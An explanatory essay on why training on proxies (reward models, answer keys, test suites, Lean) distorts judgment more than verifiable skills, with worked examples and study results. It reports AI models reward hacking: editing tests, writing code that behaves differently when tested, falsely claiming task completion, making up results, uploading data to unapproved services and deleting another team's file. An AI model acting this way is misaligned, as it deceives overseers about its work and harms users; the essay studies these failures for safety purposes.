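# Why Judgment Quality Is More Exposed to Goodhart Effects Than Verifiable Skills

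## What Goodhart effects are and why judgment may suffer more from them

Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to become less reliable once people start aiming at it. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularized the best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law matters in artificial intelligence because developers train models by rewarding high scores, and a score is nearly always a stand-in for something the developers care about more. Some stand-ins are much better than others, and wise judgment may have some of the worst. If so, training would distort judgment more than it distorts mathematics or coding.

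Suppose one language model is being trained to solve equations and another to give career advice. When the first solves 3x + 5 = 20 and answers x = 5, a program substitutes 5 for x, confirms that both sides equal 20 and issues the reward within a fraction of a second. The second hears from someone who is bored at work, has four months of savings, suspects that layoffs are coming and wants to know whether to leave. No program can check its advice this way. The developers can instead reward it based on which of two replies looks better to raters, or on how often users click a thumbs-up.

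Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that roughly 6% of a large sample of chats with Claude sought personal guidance, and that 26% of those concerned work and careers. Anthropic's researchers could not see from the transcripts what people did next, or what they would have done without the model. But *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots, cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following AI advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

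Finding out whether someone was right to quit a job is much harder. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016) describes a website where people stuck on a decision could flip a virtual coin and choose whether to follow it. Levitt collected 22,511 usable tosses over about a year, including 2,186 on the question "Should I quit my job?", and surveyed participants after two months and six months. Because chance decided who got heads, he could estimate how the change itself affected people's happiness. For important decisions as a group, the two-month estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. By six months it was large and positive, and quitting a job was among the changes with a clear gain. A trainer who stopped collecting results at two months would have learned almost nothing. Even the six-month estimate doesn't settle whether this particular bored employee should leave, because it relies on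 self-reported happiness and averages over volunteers (mostly young, male and educated) who were undecided enough to let a coin sway them.

### Targets, proxies and pressure

The target is what the trainers want, such as a correct solution or advice that serves the person who asked. The proxy is the measurable stand-in that training rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a score for each output and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of output that score well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists three sources for these scores: human annotations, labels from other AI models, and programs that check the output. A program scores the solver's work. A reward model often scores the adviser's. Developers train this second model to predict human ratings, then use it to score far more replies than people could read.

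Optimization pressure is how strongly training or selection pushes outputs toward a high proxy score. Training longer increases it, as does generating more candidates and keeping the best one. Developers reduce it by penalizing a model for moving far from its starting point. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes earlier work as finding that the gap between proxy score and true quality widens with pressure. The gap is a property of the proxy, so it can appear even when the model isn't trying to cheat.

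In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as occurring when the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapses under optimization. They sort the causes into four kinds, which often occur together. Garrabrant's short summary for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *New paper* (2018), illustrates all four with height and basketball.

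Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Height helps in basketball, so a scout who picks by height will do better than one who picks at random, but will also select for the part of height that has nothing to do with skill. A random seven-footer would probably lose to the best player, whom Garrabrant puts at 6'3". Likewise, a career adviser's top-rated reply is probably good, but its rater was probably also in a generous mood.

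Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those where anyone checked the proxy. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8'11" because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. A reward model's scores may likewise be unreliable for a style of reply that was rare in the ratings it was trained on.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone tries to achieve a goal by changing something that correlates with it but doesn't cause it. For example, someone who wants to be taller might take up basketball after noticing that good players are tall. Similarly, if good career advice tends to be long because it covers the person's circumstances, training for length will produce longer advice, but not necessarily advice that covers those circumstances.

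Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims, such as an aspiring professional basketball player who lies about his height. Reinforcement learning comes close to creating one, because it rewards the model only for its score.

### Picking the best of 1,000

Regressional Goodhart is unavoidable with any inexact measure, so it is useful to calculate how much quality is lost. Suppose a model writes 1,000 replies to one question, and the developer keeps the reply with the highest score. The replies' true quality follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score equals quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation ε. The correlation between score and quality is then 1/√(1 + ε²). *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses this formula to relate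 noise to correlation.

The largest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean (Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares ways to compute such figures). The expected quality of the chosen reply is 3.24 times the correlation. The correlations below are illustrative.

| Correlation of score with quality | Average score of the pick | Average quality of the pick | Same result from a perfect judge choosing among |
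|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 1,000 replies |
| 0.95 | 3.41 | 3.08 | just under 600 |
| 0.40 | 8.10 | 1.30 | six or seven |

At a correlation of 0.95, the developer loses very little. At 0.4, most of the work of generating 1,000 replies is wasted. The winner's score of 8.10 makes it look extraordinary, but 6.80 of those points are error. Even at this correlation, selecting from a million replies instead of 1,000 raises expected quality from 1.30 to about 1.9.

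Normal error of this sort only shrinks the gain. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign because the goal keeps rising even though its correlation with the score fades among the top scorers. It arguably hardly counts as a Goodhart effect, since a higher score is still a reason to expect higher quality. This kind of error is also the easiest to fix. If each rater's scores correlate with quality at 0.4 and the raters' errors are independent, averaging 49 raters increases the correlation to 0.95. But averaging doesn't remove errors that raters share, so if every rater overrates confident prose, the average will overrate it too.

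### When more optimization makes things worse

Quality can fall as the score rises only if the score's errors grow at the extremes or the optimizer seeks them out.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how errors in a score behave at the extremes. A bell curve has light tails, meaning very large values are so rare that they hardly matter. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large values occur often enough to dominate. Suppose the error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has much lighter tails. An enormous score then almost certainly comes from one enormous error, which carries no information about the output's quality. As the minimum score rises, the expected quality of the outputs that meet it first improves and then falls back to the starting model's average.

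Developers commonly guard against this by penalizing a model for its KL divergence, a measure of how far its distribution of outputs has moved from the starting model's, but the penalty can fail. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no penalty by producing hugely overrated outputs very slightly more often.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. When one scored 16,000 replies from an ordinary chat model, the rewards were roughly bell-shaped, and a search for inputs that would fool it found only small gains in reward. Both results suggest light-tailed error. But these were modest models by the standards of 2024, and the researchers doubted that real errors are independent of quality.

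In this model, quality returns to average but goes no lower because the error is independent of quality, so selecting for high error doesn't favor worse outputs. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* also acknowledges this limit. If errors depend on quality, expected quality can fall below average. Majka and El-Mhamdi work through a case in which worse outputs can be overrated by more, and expected quality falls to its minimum as selection tightens.

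El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for how selective to be in the heavy-tailed case. With a correlation of 0.9, picking fewer than about the top half of candidates can backfire. With 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%, and safely picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. By that standard, the 0.95 in the table would be far too low for choosing one reply in 1,000.

Optimization can also go wrong without an unusual distribution. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A model gives reply A 49% of the time, reply B 49% and reply C 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes quality with an irrelevant feature that C has a lot of, so the replies score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, and the worst reply scores highest. Yet across the model's ordinary output, reward and quality correlate at about 0.88, which would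 reassure anyone auditing the reward.

If the developer draws several replies and keeps the highest scorer, average quality first rises and then falls as the number of draws grows, even though the reward stays the same. A single draw has an average quality of 0.74. The best of five averages 0.84, because A usually wins. With 100 draws, C has probably turned up, and the average falls to 0.47. With 1,000, the winner is almost always C, and the average is 0.40.

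Experiments show the same curve. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) trained agents in small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, where they knew the true reward and could choose how far each proxy was from it. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so such falls are common but not inevitable. Their geometric analysis explains why a fall is more likely when the proxy is further from the true reward and when optimization pressure is higher. Gao and colleagues had already measured similar curves in language models.

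### Wise judgment and what exposes it

Psychologists have many theories of wisdom. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) review five of them and two attempts at a consensus, then consider what wisdom is for. "If we lived in a textbook, we would not need wisdom," they write. People need it when analysis alone cannot solve a problem, for example because the values at stake share no common scale, the choice will change what the chooser wants, or nobody can list the possible outcomes and assign them sensible probabilities. Leaving a job can involve all three difficulties.

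On this account, wise people have useful rules of thumb and manage how they use them. They know the limits of their knowledge, seek out other viewpoints and notice when a familiar rule doesn't fit the case. The consensus model from Grossmann and colleagues adds a moral grounding and a concern for the common good. Here, wise judgment means deciding well what to believe or do when considerations conflict, facts are uncertain and no rule settles the matter. This includes both a scientist choosing which hypothesis to pursue and a friend giving advice.

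Johnson and colleagues expect problems in training models to be wise, because much of wisdom lies in the reasoning behind a choice, while training typically rewards the output, and "an output may please a human judge for the wrong reasons." They suggest testing models on social dilemmas and having human raters, or models that agree with those raters, score the answers on criteria fixed in advance. This is a sensible place to start, but the scores are still a proxy for wisdom.

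Four features of judgment could make its proxies worse than those for mathematics or code. Often it has no ground truth, meaning no independently established right answer. Trainers then have to build the proxy from ratings or from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, which starts it further from the target. They also lack anything firm to audit the proxy against, so a gap can grow unseen. (Whether a Goodhart effect even needs a true target is a harder question, and it bites on moral disputes.)

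Feedback also tends to come late or never. Levitt needed six months to see a clear effect of the decisions he studied, whereas a thumbs-up arrives in seconds, so trainers reward the thumbs-up. But a response can please someone at the end of a chat without serving them well months later. People also see only the result of the option they chose, so someone who stays in a dull job doesn't find out how leaving would have gone.

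Raters may be less capable than the model they are rating. Johnson and colleagues list as an open question how humans would know if AI wisdom exceeded their own. Raters who can tell poor advice from decent advice may be unable to tell excellent advice from advice that only sounds excellent. Their scores will then track quality in the low and middle range but not at the top, where selection ends up. Hiring more of the same raters won't help much, because they will have the same difficulty. Of the four features, this one seems the most likely to make quality fall rather than just improve less.

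Finally, people disagree about what good judgment is. One rater may think good career advice puts security first, while another thinks it should favor ambition. The average of their ratings may match nobody's idea of good advice, and a model can raise its score by learning the tastes of its particular raters. This disagreement also makes drift hard to spot, because almost any change will look like an improvement to someone.

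These features are nearly the opposite of those listed by the AI researcher Jason Wei in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei argues that it is easy to train AI on a task when everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking is fast, many solutions can be checked at once, the check has little noise, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. A competition problem with an answer key meets most of these conditions, but a new diet does badly on them because it takes a moment to propose and years to test.

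Wei's argument is about how fast models will improve, but it also complicates the claim that judgment is the more exposed skill. Fast, easy checks allow much more optimization pressure. If a checker scores a model's outputs millions of times, training has a good chance of finding a flaw that only one output in a million would exploit. A slow, laborious measure can't be run often enough to create that kind of pressure, so judgment might have been partly protected if it could only be measured that way. Reward models remove much of that protection because they score a paragraph of career advice about as readily as a program checks x = 5, but far less accurately.

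### Three questions for comparing skills

Whether judgment suffers more is therefore an empirical question, and the answer can differ from one skill to the next. For a checkable skill, the gap between the measure and the target may be estimated by a rate of false positives, meaning bad outputs that the checker accepts. For judgment, it may be estimated by the measure's correlation with a better assessment that takes more work, if one exists. In both cases, the measure and the target need to agree on the highest-scoring outputs. Overall agreement isn't enough, as the three-reply example shows.

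The harm from an imperfect measure depends on how strongly training optimizes for it. The same score can be harmless when used to choose between two drafts but ruinous after a long training run. A skill trained lightly on a poor proxy may therefore turn out better than one trained heavily on a good proxy.

Divergence between a proxy and the true goal may take longer to notice in judgment than in verifiable skills. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 during training while its true reward stayed flat near zero. The researchers could see this because they had a separate measure of correctness. With the proxy alone, the run would have looked like steady progress. An equation solver's mistakes can be found by substituting its answer back into the equation, whereas finding a career adviser's mistakes might take a study like Levitt's,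 with thousands of volunteers and a six-month wait, and even that would give only an average result across the volunteers.

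## Mathematics, where a program checks the answer or the proof

For most competition problems, developers give the program an answer key, because it can't check an answer just by substituting it into an equation. They also require the model to write its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so the program can find it.

### One training step

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model this way. For each problem, the model writes 16 solutions. The program compares each final answer with the key and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. (A second reward, for keeping the reasoning separate from the answer, doesn't matter here.) The training algorithm then scores each solution against the other attempts at the same problem:

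advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 match. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each matching solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each failed one has −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model to make the matching solutions more likely and the failed ones less likely. If only one solution matches, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success on a hard problem counts for more. If all 16 match or all 16 fail, the scores don't differ and the algorithm has nothing to learn from.

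The team trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each using 32 problems with 16 solutions per problem, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training included only a slight version of the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and every 400 steps the team replaced that starting model with the latest version. There was therefore little to limit how far training on the reward could change R1-Zero, which would be reckless if the reward were a bad proxy.

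The team avoided learned reward models for mathematics, code and logic because they had observed that models exploit them during large-scale training. Retraining the reward models to prevent this would have taken more computing power and complicated the process. The team had no rule for scoring general helpfulness, so when training the final model, R1, they used a reward model trained on another DeepSeek model's preferences. They used it only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that longer training on it could lead to reward hacking.

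The same developers relied on an answer key for 10,400 training steps and a preference model for 400. The difference is a fairly direct sign of how much optimization they thought each proxy could withstand, though it isn't a controlled comparison. Even the gains from the shorter run are hard to interpret. R1's score on ArenaHard, a test in which another model judges the replies, rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in that stage, but the reward model had been trained on comparisons in ArenaHard's prompt format.

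Later work has found that models can exploit a fixed checking rule too. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), by Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), summarizes an experiment by Helff and colleagues in which models had to infer a general rule from labeled examples. The trained models often listed each example's label instead, and the checker accepted this because it looked only at the labels. Khalifa and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can also amplify tricks a model learned in earlier training. Replacing a learned scorer with a program removes the scorer's errors of taste, but the program still checks only what someone wrote it to check.

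### The verifier's law

In July 2025, Wei published his "verifier's law", under which the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Competition mathematics meets four of his five conditions well. People agree on the right answer, comparing a model's answer with the key takes a fraction of a second, and a program can compare thousands at once (DeepSeek generated 8,192 solutions at a time). The check also has very little noise, as long as the goal is only a right answer.

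All of this depends on someone having prepared the answer key, which Wei describes as doing some of the work in advance. An unsolved problem has no key. For some solved problems, checking an answer without the key takes as long as solving the problem, as with adding two 900-digit numbers.

Of the five conditions, competition mathematics fails the one about ranking. Under an answer key, a solution with one slip in the last line scores zero, the same as a page of nonsense. Wei suggests averaging the yes-or-no results over many examples, which gives a model a graded score but doesn't show which of two failed solutions came closer. Other mathematical problems meet all five conditions. Wei's example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1, where a program can measure every candidate. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that guesses and checks on a large scale, has improved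 on known results for problems like this.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to verify. He also notes that benchmarks without the first four properties struggle to become popular. This weakens his argument because it leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. Even where the law holds, the noise condition and the kind of noise determine whether a high score still means what it did before training.

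### How many accepted answers are wrong

Checkers reject some right answers, for instance when the key has 0.5 and the program fails to recognize 1/2, and they accept some wrong ones. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts are right and the checker rejects 5% of those. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 190 of the 200 right ones. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also accepts 8 of the 800 wrong ones, so about 4% of accepted answers are wrong. With a false-positive rate of 30%, it accepts 240 wrong answers, more than the 190 right ones.

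| Attempts that are right | False-positive rate | Right answers accepted, per 1,000 attempts | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 190 | 8 | 4% |
| 20% | 30% | 190 | 240 | 56% |
| 2% | 1% | 19 | 9.8 | 34% |
| 80% | 30% | 760 | 60 | 7% |

The same checker is much less trustworthy on hard problems. When only 2% of attempts are right, a 1% false-positive rate leaves a third of the accepted answers wrong.

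The harm from false positives depends on how they are spread. If every wrong answer has the same 30% chance of passing, a wrong answer gets an average reward of 0.30 and a right one gets 0.95. Training still moves toward right answers, but more slowly. Now suppose the false-positive rate is only 1%, but all of it comes from a single trick that always passes. The trick gets a reward of 1.00, so training favors it over right answers, and the false-positive rate climbs as the model uses it more. A low rate measured before training is therefore little reassurance unless the errors are scattered.

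### Why training doesn't undo accepted errors

In that example, the trick wins because the checker sometimes rejects right answers. Moya and colleagues remove this advantage by assuming that the checker accepts every right answer, and they show that accepted errors can still persist or grow. Each accepted response earns 1 and each rejected response earns 0, so

average reward = P(right) + P(wrong but accepted)

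Moving 10 percentage points of probability from wrong answers that the checker accepts to right ones leaves the total probability of acceptance unchanged, so the reward provides no incentive for that shift. A model that always gives wrong answers the checker accepts already has a perfect score.

Accepted errors can also gain ground on the way there. Take one problem with three possible responses, of which one is right, one is wrong but accepted, and one is rejected. Moya and colleagues work out how the balance between the two accepted responses shifts in a simple model of training. The logarithm of the ratio of accepted errors to right answers changes at the rate

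(1 − P(accepted)) × (P(wrong but accepted) − P(right))

Whichever accepted response is more common increases its lead. Suppose the model starts by giving the right answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer that the checker accepts 20% of the time. The equations predict that right answers will rise to a peak of about 17%, when the checker accepts about 75% of responses, then fall to 6.5% by the time it accepts 99%. If the two starting rates are swapped, right answers reach about 92.5% at that point, with the same checker and reward.

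Moya and colleagues note that neural networks needn't follow this pattern, because it comes from the way the simple model shares probability among responses. But the pattern suggests one reason why Goodhart effects have been mild in competition mathematics. Wrong answers scatter over many values, and the answer key rejects nearly all of them, so no single accepted error is likely to start out more probable than the correct answer.

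Training records alone aren't enough to tell whether the checker is accepting wrong answers. Two runs with the same checker and the same random choices will have the same responses, rewards and updates, even if every accepted answer is right in one run and some are wrong in the other. An alarm that relies only on those records will therefore go off in both runs or in neither. Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point has a similar limit, because it restricts how far the model moves but not whether it moves toward errors.

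Moya and colleagues tested this on a small language model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The checker read only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which those two were right and the earlier ones were wrong. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had planted the shortcut and shown the model examples of it beforehand, so the 2.2% is weak evidence about ordinary mathematics training.

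To repair this, the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted responses for true correctness and used the results to push the model away from accepted errors. After that, 95.2% of responses were correct. Auditing every accepted response raised this only to 97.2%. Mathematics is unusually well suited to such audits, because someone can solve a problem a second way or check the full argument.

### From answers to proofs

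Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the method is unsound, since cancelling the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4 when the answer is 1/2. A final-answer checker gives the first solution full reward. That is correct if the target is a right answer, but a false positive if the target is sound reasoning. Such false positives can be common. Someone who guesses on a question with three options will be right a third of the time, which is close to the 30% in the table.

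Training on many problems gives some protection, because a method like this fails far more often than it works. But it only removes reasoning that makes the model get fewer answers right. The training in *DeepSeek-R1* rewarded R1-Zero's answers and didn't constrain how it reached them, so its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The team later added a reward for sticking to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

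Proof checking closes most of this gap. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes the statement of a theorem and then a proof, and the software checks that every step follows. A developer can use Lean in the same training step as before by giving the model a fixed statement, having it write several proofs and rewarding those that Lean accepts. The model can't be rewarded for a lucky guess, because there is no final answer to guess. But Lean also rejects a good idea if the model can't spell it out in complete formal detail, so rewards can be very sparse.

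### VP ≠ VNP

Two proofs from November 2026 show how much this kind of checking can achieve. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the still unproved conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Valiant's conjecture is about two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Bigger grids have far more terms, but shortcuts for the determinant keep the number of additions and multiplications polynomial in the grid's width n, meaning below some fixed power of n. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut.

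Anthropic released a proof on November 23, and OpenAI released another later the same day. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives both results. Up to constants in the exponent, Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least exp((log n)^(4/3)) operations, and OpenAI's shows that it takes at least exp((log n)^(5/4)). Both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, since n^k equals exp(k log n), but they are far below the roughly 2^n operations that the best known method uses.

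An internal Claude model found Anthropic's result and wrote both the 70-page paper and the formal proof, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). The formal proof has about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI's proof took a different route and came with 440,000 lines, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元. For more than 40 years, nobody had proved a lower bound for the permanent of higher order than n² log n.

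A model searching for a proof with a checker can discard any number of failed attempts and keep the one that passes. If the checker is Lean, that attempt is a proof of the formal statement no matter how many others failed. Selection this strong would often favor lucky attempts if the judge were noisy. Proof search with a checker is the clearest case in which very strong optimization pressure produced what people wanted.

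### What a proof checker leaves open

Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one its author had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives an attempted statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless, since Lean will reject every attempt to prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is worse. If the assumptions contradict each other, for example by requiring n to be both above and below 3, any conclusion follows and Lean will accept the proof.

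VP ≠ VNP needs careful wording. In number systems of "characteristic 2", 1 + 1 = 0, so plus and minus are the same and the permanent equals the determinant. Saying that the permanent is hard would be false there, so a proof for those systems has to use a different polynomial.

An expert can usually compare a formal statement with its intended meaning quickly, but not always. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard library. For the classification of finite simple groups, which a system from the company Axiom has proved, about 5,600 lines of definitions are crucial. The best evidence that those definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

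Papers can also come with Lean code that proves something other than their main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, with code for about 290 of the theorems. In around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. For Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, the code proves one of the paper's corollaries. Lean itself has also had a bug that could let through a false proof. People can look for both kinds of problem, and mathematicians tend to find errors fast. Within about five weeks of the release, three papers had been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

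A proof can be correct without helping anyone understand why the theorem is true. Mathematicians want that understanding too, but Lean checks only correctness. On his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz on OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem she had worked on for years. The proof has a Lean certificate, but she found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help." In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen had a similar but milder reaction to a proof in his own field. He presumed it was correct, partly because of the reported Lean version, but called OpenAI's account of the reasoning "opaque."

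Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem was worth proving. It accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 just as it accepts a proof of VP ≠ VNP. A model that chose its own theorems and earned 1 for each accepted proof could score very well by proving endless variations on 2 + 2 = 4. People valued VP ≠ VNP because Valiant had picked out the question and complexity theorists had come to see it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. Training a model to pick questions that well would require a different reward, which no answer key or proof checker can supply.

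## Coding, where tests check part of what is wanted

A proof in Lean covers every case its theorem mentions, but few programs come with a proof. Developers usually run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with what they expect. These checks, called a test suite, cover only a sample of the program's behavior.

Suppose a model writes a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except century years that aren't divisible by 400. A function that leaves out the exception gets three years wrong in every 400, or 0.75%. If the test suite uses 20 years picked at random, the faulty function has an 86% chance of passing. Even with 400 random years, it would pass about 5% of the time. A programmer who knows the rule can catch the mistake with a single test, the year 1900. So a suite's value depends more on whether its author thought of the inputs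 that make the function fail than on how many tests it has.

That was an ordinary mistake. Suppose instead that the model can see the 20 test years and writes a function that stores the right answers for those years and returns "no" for all others. The function passes every time, and adding more visible tests only makes the stored list longer. This is reward hacking, which is gaining reward in a way that doesn't serve the target.

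Tests also miss anything their author didn't measure. A function that calculates a shopper's discount could return the right price every time while writing card numbers to a public log. It is mostly up to reviewers to judge whether code is secure, readable and easy to change later, and this is more like judging career advice than checking that x = 5.

### How often models cheat on tests

A model may pass an ordinary task legitimately or by cheating, so counting cheats means reading a lot of code. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this in *ImpossibleBench* by making legitimate success impossible. They took tasks from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, which has self-contained algorithm problems, and SWE-bench, which has repairs to real software spread over many files. A language model then altered the tests to contradict the written instructions.

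In the leap-year task, a "one-off" alteration would change one expected answer, so that the test required 2023 to be a leap year. A "conflicting" alteration would keep the original test and add its opposite, so that 2023 had to be both a leap year and not one. The researchers told the models to prioritize the instructions over the tests and not to change the tests, so any model that passed had cheated. For SWE-bench, they discarded altered tests that the known correct fix could still pass.

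GPT-5, the best performer of the eight models they tested, had these cheating rates:

| Tasks | Conditions | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | Strict instructions | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict instructions | 54% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Looser instructions | 66% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict instructions, plus an option to stop and call a human | 9% |
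| LiveCodeBench, one-off | Strict instructions | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Loose instructions | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Strict instructions | 1% |

Some models mostly edited the tests. Others also wrote code that behaved differently when it was being tested.

A few sentences of instructions can move the rate from 92% to 1%, so the rate isn't a fixed trait of the model. The loosest instructions told models to pass all the tests, and a model that satisfied a wrong test was arguably doing what it was told. A human contractor might also assume that the client's test was right and the written description was out of date. The strict instructions told models to stop and explain any flawed test, which makes the 54% harder to excuse. None of these tasks could be passed legitimately, so the rates don't show how often GPT-5 cheated in ordinary work.

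Developers now run similar tests themselves and report the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks at release. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces Anthropic's table for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and 12.5% of the time when prompted not to. For its predecessor, Opus 4.6, the default rate was also 45%, but the prompt reduced it only to 37.5%. So the newer model did much better, but only when asked not to cheat. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests perhaps 40 attempts per model, so gaps of a few points mean little.

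Apollo Research, a safety lab, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) quote both this figure and the 45% for Opus 4.7, which measures something different, and add that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Running the program would expose GPT-5.5's false claim that it had completed the task.

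Rates in everyday use are far lower. OpenAI found that in about 0.25% of real coding tasks from its own employees, GPT-5.6 Sol took actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. These included making up research results and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. Agents now do so many tasks that even this low rate would produce many such actions.

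The newest comparison, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 1, 2026), reports how often agents from 20 models cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rest of the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

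The order among the leaders is uncertain because the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also counts behavior other than test gaming. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. Its rates therefore can't be compared with GPT-5's 76% to show a decline. They show that models released within months of each other can have very different rates, so training on tests doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating.

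### Replacing the tests with a learned scorer

A test suite is an imperfect proxy, but trainers of judgment usually have to make do with a learned scorer. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) compared the two kinds of proxy on the same programs. The first experiment used a toy language with six instructions: add 1, subtract 1, double, triple, negate and square. Each of the 60 tasks had a hidden program four instructions long. A candidate program's true reward was the share of eight inputs on which its output matched the hidden program's.

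One selector ran the candidates and picked the one with the highest true reward. The other used a scorer trained on 1,000 labeled programs per task to rate the candidates without running them. The scorer based its ratings only on a program's length and on how often each instruction and each adjacent pair of instructions appeared, so it could easily miss what a program computes. For example, "add 1, double, square, negate" turns 2 into −36, but swapping the first two steps gives −25 with the same instructions.

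With a single random candidate, true reward averaged 0.079 under either method. Selecting from 2,048 candidates by running them raised it to 0.831. When a learned scorer made the selection, true reward peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.104 at 2,048, while the score kept rising. The scorer's picks had 64% of the true reward achieved by running the candidates when there were 16 to choose from, 31% with 512 and 13% with 2,048.

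This is the rise and fall expected from the three-reply example, but the language allows only about 46,000 programs, and the scorer was deliberately crude. Even at its worst, selection by the scorer did slightly better than picking at random.

The fall also did not reappear in a larger version with ten instructions and about 10 billion possible programs. There, true reward under a crude scorer leveled off at about 0.19, and the small drop after that could have been chance. With a stronger scorer, true reward kept climbing up to 4,096 candidates, from 0.056 to 0.357. So a better scorer can withstand far more selection, although running the programs still worked much better.

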